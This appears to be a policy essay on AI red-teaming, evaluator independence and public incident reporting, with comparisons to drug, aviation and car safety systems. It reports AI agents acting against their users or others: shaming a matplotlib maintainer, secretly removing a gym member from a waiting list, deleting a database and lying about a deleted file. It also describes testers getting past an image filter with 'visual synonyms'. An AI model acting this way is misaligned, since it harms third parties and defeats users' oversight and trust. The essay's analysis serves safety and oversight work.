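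Outsiders can examine the DEF CON dataset, which contains conversations that drew out harmful content. Humane Intelligence used it in 2024 to set up a programme that pays people for finding bias. Researchers can also check whether they agree with the judges, which they couldn't do from a headline number alone. But the dataset covers only the 21 tasks. One interviewee in the Data & Society study said that people given a list of possible failures tend to rely on it even when the organisers encourage them to look further.

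The two American exercises in 2024 are harder to assess. Kennedy and colleagues argue that all three of that year's exercises produced meaningful results and that other countries could copy them, but they don't report how many attacks succeeded, how serious the flaws were, or what the companies fixed. Several of them worked for the organisers, so they were judging their own events. Enrolment is also a poor measure of effort, because some of the 457 people may have tried only a few prompts.

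The figure of 139 for the CAMLIS exercise is little better, because readers can't tell how many of the 139 were new to the companies or whether a staff team would have found them quickly. Outsiders know more about the Singapore exercise because Humane Intelligence and IMDA, Singapore's media authority, published an evaluation report in February 2025 with figures for the successful attacks. The government is using the results to build new tests.

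The exercises show that a government can recruit hundreds of testers without asking for qualifications and then pick a smaller team by performance. Kennedy and colleagues write that the CAMLIS team still came from many backgrounds and disciplines. Organisers therefore don't have to give up skill to get variety. However, a contest that rewards the most successful attacks may exclude people who are slower but notice unusual harms.

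### OpenAI's outside testers

OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons:

- Outsiders discover new risks. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice.
- They look for ways round safeguards. DALL-E testers got past a filter for sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look similar.
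- They supply knowledge that the company lacks. Scientists judged how well the o1 models could plan biology experiments.
- Their independence makes the results more credible.

The company first decides which risks to examine, based on early test results and how it expects people to use the model. It then looks for people suited to testing those risks. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act alone or seek power; for DALL-E 3, misinformation and bias in images. It also considers testers' profession, education, age, gender, location and languages. Outside testers can suggest other risks once they start testing.

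OpenAI then chooses which version of the model the testers see, which strongly affects what they can find. Testers who get an early version without safeguards learn what the model is capable of, but some of their findings will be out of date by release. If they get the finished product instead, they learn what customers will experience, but users may find the same problems first.

These are sensible ways to plan a test, and OpenAI has described its testers' backgrounds and the areas they covered in several system cards. But they give the company a great deal of influence over the results. Suppose it invites 20 biologists and nobody who works with eating disorders. Even if the biologists do excellent work, the system card will contain no findings about eating disorders, and a reader could easily take this as good news. This can happen just because the company misjudges which risks are important.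 It doesn't require choosing friendly testers, and Ahmad and colleagues offer no sign that OpenAI did so.

Pay and confidentiality agreements add to this influence, though most people accept the need for both because testers have to earn a living and developers have to keep unreleased products secret. Testers told Singh and colleagues that the agreements discouraged them from speaking publicly. Some also kept safety problems from the company that had hired them, because they feared that discussing a problem under the agreement would make it a breach to write about that problem later.

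A confidentiality agreement can therefore keep a developer from getting the findings it is paying for. A narrower agreement would help. It could list what testers must keep secret, such as unreleased features and working attacks, and let them discuss everything else after a fixed date. This would especially suit campaigners, who often know more about a harm than other testers do and have the most to lose by keeping quiet about it.

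One of the people Singh and colleagues interviewed suggested that governments and charitable foundations, rather than developers, should pay testers. Ahmad and colleagues think people outside the company should set the thresholds for acceptable risk, but they do not go as far as proposing outside funding.

### Rules for independent evaluators

An evaluator can take money from the company it tests, from donors or from the government, and critics object to all three.

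Anthropic directly pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better but did not yet exist. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

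A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may meet that standard because it is so large that it could probably afford to lose the contract. But it has built part of its business around Claude, and a damaging report might alarm its own clients.

Many non-profit evaluators rely on donors instead. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections among the 12 member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, AI companies, and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that help create evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member organisation,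 Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and for a charity in the movement. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspected those companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports similar attacks on evaluators' ties to the movement.

Connections like these don't show that anyone changed a result, and METR has published unflattering findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI. Bak-Coleman says his point is about the structure, which the public has to be able to trust, and not about individual people's motives. The objection is strongest on questions where the donors, evaluators and companies share an outlook. All three may pay more attention to the risk that AI escapes human control than to a chatbot that encourages eating disorders, and disclosing shareholdings wouldn't reveal that.

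Government funding doesn't guarantee independence either. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI safety centre, an independent part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Testers in that position might hesitate to publish results that would embarrass the administration or a company it favoured.

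Since every source of funding can bias evaluators, they need rules to limit that bias, and the simplest is to disclose conflicts of interest. Under METR's policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff describe any conflict and how the person concerned contributed, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges praises this openness but points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. Disclosure lets readers give a report less weight, but it doesn't prevent someone with a conflict from writing it.

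Evaluators should also tell readers what evidence they relied on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the evaluators saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, and that they tried to mark every conclusion that rested on nonpublic evidence. A sceptical reader can then give those conclusions less weight.

Payment should never depend on what an evaluator concludes. A bonus for a clean report would encourage testers to miss flaws, while a payment for each successful attack encourages them to count the same flaw many times, as some of Anthropic's crowdworkers did. Flat fees avoid both problems, but an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer will still worry about whether its contract will be renewed. A long contract that the developer can't cancel after a bad report would help, as would a limit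 on how much of an evaluator's income may come from one company.

Rotating red-team members limits how close they become to the staff of the company they test. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, which supplies their equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive details. After several years they would know Anthropic's systems very well and might think of its staff as colleagues. If METR replaced two of the six each year, nobody would stay longer than three years and most of the team would always have some experience.

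A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a company and its evaluator. Without one, an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to go easy on it. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires both rotation and a cooling-off period for financial auditors. The lead partner on a listed company's audit has to step aside after five years, and an audit firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year.

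AI evaluators would find such rules harder to follow. Kennedy and colleagues note that most people who can run expert evaluations at scale work for AI developers, so an evaluator that refused to hire them would lose much of the available talent. It could instead keep former employees away from assessments of their old company for a year or two and let them test its competitors.

These rules suit evaluators whose conclusions the public relies on. They make less sense for a company's own red team, whose job is to help the company improve. Singh and colleagues distinguish between an auditor's freedom from conflicts of interest and the "independence of mind" that a red team needs, which is the willingness to tell an employer that it is wrong. A staff team can have that quality, but outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

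### Whether diverse teams find more

Supporters of diverse teams can point to many people who noticed flaws because of their backgrounds, such as the doctor and the student from India. These examples show that varied testers find different flaws, but not that varied teams find more flaws in the same time or that the additional flaws are serious.

The evidence on quality is mixed. In a 2024 post that Singh and colleagues cite, Anthropic wrote that community exercises tend to reveal many general types of harm without examining the most dangerous ones in depth, but it thought they came closest to showing how a model behaves in public use. Even a simple count depends on who counts, as the disagreements over Anthropic's 2022 attacks showed.

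Public events can't show whether a team's mix of backgrounds affects what it finds, because they change several things at once. A team of 457 volunteers is more varied than a staff team of ten, but it is also much larger, and would probably find more flaws even if all its members had the same background. The volunteers also work from different instructions, and success rates vary with how the instructions are worded.

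Suppose a team of specialists and a mixed team of the same size spend equal time on one model. The specialists find 20 flaws and the mixed team finds 35, but each team finds 6 serious ones. If 3 of the serious flaws appear on both lists, the mixed team adds 3 new ones to what the specialists found. A second team of specialists might also find 6 serious flaws, but if 5 were already on the first team's list, it would add only 1. The mixed team would then be the better addition, even though it found no more serious flaws than either specialist team.

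A finding's value depends on more than its severity. An auditor of algorithms told Singh and colleagues that a biased portrayal of nurses matters less if nobody uses the model to draw nurses. He wanted companies to follow red-teaming with research on how people use a product after its release. By that standard, a minor flaw that millions of people encounter every day could be a more valuable finding than a severe one that takes a specialist two weeks to trigger. Ordinary users are more likely than specialists to know which flaws are common.

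Neither Singh and colleagues nor Kennedy and colleagues report a controlled comparison of teams. Developers or government institutes could run one with testers they already recruit. They would randomly assign people to mixed teams or to teams whose members have similar backgrounds, and give every team the same model, hours, pay and instructions. An automated attacker could run alongside them. Reviewers who didn't know which team had found each flaw would then remove duplicates, rate the severity of the rest, and estimate how often ordinary users would encounter them. The reviewers would need varied backgrounds too, because a panel of programmers might dismiss the kinds of flaws that mixed teams are meant to find.

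## What public reporting has yielded

People who use AI products every day run into failures that no red team thought to test for. Collecting their reports is worthwhile if some are serious and tell the developer or regulator something new, and if staff can find those reports among the rest. The public has filed many reports about AI, but there is little evidence about how many told developers something new. Medicine, aviation and car safety have longer records on both that question and the cost of public reporting.

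### Databases built from news stories

By September 2026 the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1697 and report number 7977. These are serial numbers, so they only roughly indicate the database's size. Most reports are press articles, and editors group articles about the same event, which is why there are nearly five reports per incident.

Incident 1697 concerns a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who reportedly used a network of licence-plate cameras to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The entry is based on a press article that covers his guilty plea. An AI developer could learn little from the incident, because the cameras seem to have worked as intended and the officer misused them. It is more useful to police forces, which could learn, for instance, to check who searches for which plates.

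The AIAAIC Repository works similarly. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared reporting systems in nine US industries where accidents can kill, and used them to judge what AI incident reporting still lacks. They call the AI databases a good first step, but find that entries often lack the information needed to prevent a repeat. Industry and government contribute little to the databases, and most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. By contrast, the US directory of dam incidents draws on federal programmes, dam engineers, professional organisations and private collections.

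Reliance on the press also affects what the databases contain. A project at MIT used a language model to classify every incident in the AI Incident Database, and found that about half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. The share linked to fraud and scams rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share blamed on systems that weren't capable or robust enough fell. AI may have become more reliable and more useful to criminals. The trends may also reflect what the press chooses to cover, since a faked video of a politician makes a better news story than a chatbot that gives a tenant the wrong deadline for an appeal. The two explanations can't be separated using the database.

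### The Loss of Control Observatory

The UK's Loss of Control Observatory searches posts on X for cases in which an AI system seems to have deceived its user or ignored instructions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs the observatory with funding from the AI Security Institute. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件* (2026) that the observatory counted 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 1,664 for the year by late August.

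*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains how the Observatory's researchers arrive at such figures. "Scheming" here means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what the developer or user wants. For the five months to 12 March 2026, the researchers collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of these. A stronger model read the remaining 183,420, including any screenshots, and scored each out of 9. A score of 5 meant that the post contained clear evidence and that scheming or something close to it was a more likely explanation than an ordinary mistake. The model gave 895 posts at least a 5, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

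Most of the cases were minor. The model scored 516 of them at 5 and only 30 at 7 or above. The highest score, an 8, went to an agent that had offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When the volunteer in charge rejected it, the agent published a blog post shaming him. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes a more recent case in which a personal agent, without its user's knowledge, removed an Australian gym member from the waiting list for a popular class so that the user could have the place.

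These reports are useful because they come from ordinary use rather than tests, which a model may recognise. The Observatory's researchers found behaviour in real products that scientists had previously reported only from experiments. They concluded that news-based databases had missed much of it, since journalists rarely write about incidents such as a coding agent lying about a deleted file.

Some of the posts could be fake. A link to a shared conversation is hard to forge, but many incidents involve agents working outside a chat window, and the only evidence for those is usually a screenshot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed their scoring model to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and ordinary errors. To check the model, they had two experts score 52 posts. The model's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. This was slightly better than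 the experts' agreement with each other (0.70).

The model was checked on only 52 posts before it read 183,420. If it wrongly accepted just 0.3% of those, it would add about 550 false reports, more than half of the 895 it accepted. A check on 52 posts could easily miss an error that rare. The individual incidents researchers have investigated, such as the one at matplotlib, are therefore stronger evidence than the total.

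### Why the counts are not rates

Nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks people give to AI systems, so the Observatory's 1,664 incidents can't be converted into a rate of failures per task. Without that rate, a rise in incidents could simply reflect more use. If an agent misbehaves once in every 10,000 tasks, doubling its tasks will double the incidents, even though the agent is no more dangerous.

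Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for growing discussion of scheming. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the five months they studied, from 65 to 319, while posts that seemed to be about scheming rose only 1.7-fold. More discussion therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But the comparison doesn't account for growth in the use of agents, which have more opportunities than chatbots to do something their users didn't want.

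Even the trend depends on which months one compares. News reports in August emphasised that the count nearly doubled between June and July, but July's 306 incidents are slightly fewer than the 319 the project found in the month to 12 March. Unless the researchers have changed their method, the summer increase only returned the count to its early spring level.

Other lists give different totals because they count different things. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which accompanies METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, including 25 that involved both overreach and deception. The monitor behind the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) works from news reports and covers all of the Observatory's July incidents in a single entry. A politician could truthfully cite 1, 44 or 306,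 but none of these totals measures how likely an agent is to misbehave.

The counts are probably too low as well as unreliable. Eastern Eye notes that for an incident to be counted, someone has to notice it, recognise that it matters and post about it on X, and that most of this year's cases came from software developers using AI at work. Nurses and tenants who encounter similar failures may never appear in the figures.

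### Fixes and complaints

At least one public post clearly led to a fix. In 2025 a user of Replit, a service that builds software with AI, complained on X that its agent had deleted his database. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the attention his post received forced Replit to update the agent. A single report can therefore work, but this one needed an audience, and a less prominent customer with the same complaint might have waited weeks for an answer.

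The victims of an incident may also have evidence that the developer lacks. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the US security institute IST, draws on Hugging Face's account of recent incidents involving AI agents. A company that finds an AI agent has broken into its systems can describe the damage regardless of what the agent's developer discloses.

Developers still know far more than the public. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had behaved unexpectedly. Many public reports may therefore describe something already in a company's logs. But logs can be hard to interpret without the user's explanation. They might record that an agent edited a gym's waiting list, but not whether its user wanted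 that.

Official channels have produced much less evidence, and California has yet to publish its first annual summary. According to the OECD's monitor, consumer groups across Europe complained in May 2026 that AI moderation at Google, Meta and TikTok had failed to remove fraudulent financial advertisements. They complained under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that the AI Act's complaints tool doesn't cover. Complaints like these could show whether organised watchdog groups have more success than individuals, but only once the authorities have decided how to respond.

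### What patients, pilots and drivers have reported

Medicine provides the best comparison between reports from the public and from professionals. Britain's Yellow Card scheme collects reports of suspected side effects of medicines from doctors and pharmacists, and since 2005 patients across the country have also been able to file them. Anthony Avery and colleagues (2011) evaluated the first two years of patient reporting, when patients sent 5,180 reports and professionals sent 20,949. Patients typically described three suspected reactions per report and professionals two. Patients also wrote more about how a reaction had affected their lives and reported a different mix of drugs and symptoms.

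The researchers then tested whether the patients' reports added anything to the professionals' reports. They searched for drugs and reactions that appeared together unusually often, first in the professionals' reports alone and then in both sets combined. Adding the patients' reports drew attention to 47 serious reactions that were not in the official product information. It also hid a few patterns that had stood out in the professionals' reports, though fewer than it revealed. The patterns were leads to investigate, and some may have been coincidences. Still, the study shows that people without training can notice things that experts miss or don't write down.

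A smaller study from an emergency department had similar results. Wei and Heim report that healthcare staff identified the most new incidents, but that patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also helped identify incidents.

Aviation shows why reports need to reach other companies. In 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's. Two years later the US government opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, controllers and others report dangerous situations in confidence.

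The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines and can punish pilots, so it asked NASA, which can't fine anyone, to run the system. NASA guarantees anonymity, and people who report can receive some protection from penalties. Wei and Heim call the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting. They found few systems that tried both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because the two aims usually call for opposite rules: people won't describe their own errors if they fear a fine, but an investigator who wants to hold somebody responsible needs names.

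AI companies now face the same conflict. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that in September OpenAI announced a way of reporting its models' misbehaviour and revealed six more worrying incidents. Two months later California sued the company over 80 loss-of-control incidents, according to Linford (2026) in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*. The state may have had good grounds, and a reporting scheme shouldn't give companies immunity for serious negligence. But other companies' lawyers could reasonably advise them to reveal less. It would help if one body collected reports for learning and another could investigate and impose penalties.

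Having several channels can also make the record more complete. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's records. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that other people had filed.

The US road-safety agency received plenty of complaints about cars but had too few people to read them. In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million small cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. A compensation fund later linked the fault to 124 deaths. Drivers had complained for years, and agency officials had twice considered an investigation and decided against it. In 2015 the US transport department's inspector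 general found that one employee did the initial screening of consumer complaints and set aside roughly 90% of them.

The drivers had noticed the fault, but their complaints didn't protect anyone until somebody connected them to the crashes. Wei and Heim cite research finding that public reports to regulators improve product safety, especially when the regulator can act on them. They add that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make its own work look bad, which is another argument for having a separate body collect them.

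### Where the comparison with AI fails

The aviation model suits AI companies' employees better than it suits the public. Pilots are trained to know what a normal flight looks like, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may not realize the answer is wrong, so some of the most harmful errors will never produce a report. Pilots also have a strong reason to file, because a report can protect them from a penalty. A chatbot's customer faces no penalty and gains little from spending twenty minutes on a form.

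Drug regulators can turn a count of reports into a rough rate by comparing it with the number of prescriptions, and aviation officials can do the same with the number of flights. A medicine also stays chemically the same for decades, so reports from different years concern the same product. But an AI developer can change a model every few weeks, and by the time fifty people have reported a flaw, the version they used may no longer exist.

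Some of these differences favour AI. A doctor can't give a patient a dangerous drug again to confirm a side effect, but an engineer can run the same prompt a thousand times without hurting anyone. A developer can also fix a hosted model directly, whereas General Motors had to persuade millions of drivers to visit a garage. A good report about AI can therefore be more useful than a good report about a car. Wei and Heim consider agricultural pesticides the closest match for AI, since many different people handle them and they harm people far from where they were sprayed. Farm workers, poison centres, doctors, laboratories and several government departments each supply only part of the information about them.

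### How AI-written reports changed curl

A public reporting channel can quickly become too much work to run, as the programmers who maintain curl found. Curl is free software for transferring data, used in phones, cars and games consoles. The project used to pay people who found security flaws, and AI made it easy for people hoping for a reward to send in convincing reports of flaws that didn't exist. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports that in January 2026 the project received seven submissions in sixteen hours, and had received 20 since the start of the year. A false report can take hours to disprove because somebody has to read the code it describes.

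Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, tried several ways to discourage people from sending bad reports. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that he first required people to state whether they had used AI. Three or four admitted it, and then people stopped doing so. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little, but not well enough. The project ended its reward programme at the end of January to remove the incentive.

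By April, junk reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg wrote in the blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that curl had returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March and was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate. Between 15% and 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Many others described real bugs that weren't security problems. Almost every report now involved AI, and Stenberg expected curl to publish perhaps 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, which would be a record.

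Better AI tools are probably a bigger cause of the change than the end of curl's rewards. When someone asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The rewards had ended weeks earlier, which may have played a part. But people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they had noticed the same trend, and curl's rules can't explain what happened there.

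The experience weakens the objection that AI will always fill public channels with nonsense. But it leaves maintainers with a harder problem, because they can't ignore accurate reports. At a confirmation rate of 15%, they have to assess six or seven reports to find each vulnerability, then write a fix and warn users.

Public reports about AI models may improve more slowly than reports about curl. A security tool can run the code and show that it crashes, but a person still has to judge a report that a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice.

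### Sorting 10,000 reports

How much work a reporting channel takes to run depends heavily on what share of the reports are serious. Suppose an office receives 10,000 reports, of which 200 are serious, and uses an automatic filter that passes 90% of the serious reports and 5% of the rest. Staff then have 670 reports to read, 180 of them serious, and the filter misses 20 serious ones. More than one in four of the reports staff read is serious, which makes careful reading worthwhile.

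The same filter does much worse if the share of serious reports falls from 2% to 0.2%. This can happen because there are fewer serious reports or many more other reports.

| | 200 serious in 10,000 | 20 serious in 10,000 | 200 serious in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious reports passed on | 180 | 18 | 180 |
| Other reports passed on | 490 | 499 | 4,990 |
| Total for staff to read | 670 | 517 | 5,170 |
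| Share of these that are serious | 27% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Serious reports missed | 20 | 2 | 20 |

In the middle column, the staff read almost as much as before but find one serious report in every 29 instead of one in every four. They may start to skim, and the filter's 90% success rate won't help if a tired reader then dismisses a serious report. In the last column, which describes a flood of AI-written reports, the office has to read nearly eight times as much to find the same 180 serious cases.

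If each report takes half an hour to read and staff time costs $100 an hour, reading 670 reports costs $33,500 and reading 5,170 costs $258,500. An office that received 5,170 reports every month would spend about $3.1 million a year to read them. That would fit within the budget Croxton and colleagues estimated for a national reporting hub, but investigating the serious cases would cost far more than reading them.

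The office could bring the workload back down by making its filter stricter. Passing only 0.5% of the weaker reports, a tenth as many as before, would leave the staff with 679 reports if the filter still caught 90% of serious cases. But a stricter filter usually rejects more serious reports too. If it caught only 60%, the office would miss 80 serious cases rather than 20. Checking a random sample of rejected reports is a better approach, but a sample of a few hundred would probably contain no serious cases and could wrongly reassure the managers. With 200 serious cases in 100,000 reports and a filter that catches 90% of them, only about one rejected report in 4,700 is serious.

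The real proportions may be even less favourable. Only about one in 200 of the posts that passed the Observatory's first filter counted as credible, and the researchers needed an AI model to read them because people would have taken years. An official channel should attract better reports than a search of X, since filing a report takes effort. But that effort won't deter anyone for long if an AI agent can complete the form in five seconds.

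### Rules that the evidence favours

A form should ask for evidence that staff can check. Curl's question about AI use failed because people could lie, and the answer wouldn't have shown whether the flaw was real. A link to the original conversation or a prompt that repeats the failure is much more useful, and FLARE-AI already asks for some of these details. But requiring every report to include a working example would exclude people who were harmed and can't reproduce what happened. Staff could accept their reports separately and look for patterns, as the Yellow Card scheme does. MedWatch, a US medicines system described by Wei and Heim, has different forms for different groups, so the public doesn't have to answer questions written for specialists.

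People also need to be able to report without their names becoming known. NASA returns the part of the aviation form with the person's name on it as proof of filing and keeps no copy. If the reports had been anonymous from the start, its analysts could not have called to ask what happened. For AI reports, an inbox like the EU's whistleblower tool would let staff ask the same kind of follow-up questions. Stenberg's trouble with new accounts suggests that the office should also record which senders have been reliable, so that staff can read their next reports sooner.

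There is less evidence on whether replies encourage people to keep reporting. None of the studies above compares channels where people get replies with channels where they don't. NASA publishes a monthly bulletin that shows pilots what others have learned from reports. An office for AI reports could send one update to everyone who reported the same flaw, which would take much less work than writing to each person.

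The office needs people to investigate reports as well as read them, and it should add staff as the number of credible reports rises. The road-safety agency's single screener and curl's small team show how easily an organisation can invite public reports without planning how to handle them. Governments could ask AI developers to pay for this work based on how many people use their products, without letting them choose which reports receive attention.

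The office should publish reports after someone has checked the evidence, and each entry should state what that person confirmed. An editor who has only read a news story should say so, and one who has reproduced the failure should give the model's version and the number of attempts. Urgent warnings can go out sooner if they are clearly labeled as provisional. The office should also publish how many reports it received, how many it checked and how many led to a fix, since people now have almost no way to tell whether an official channel for AI complaints is working.
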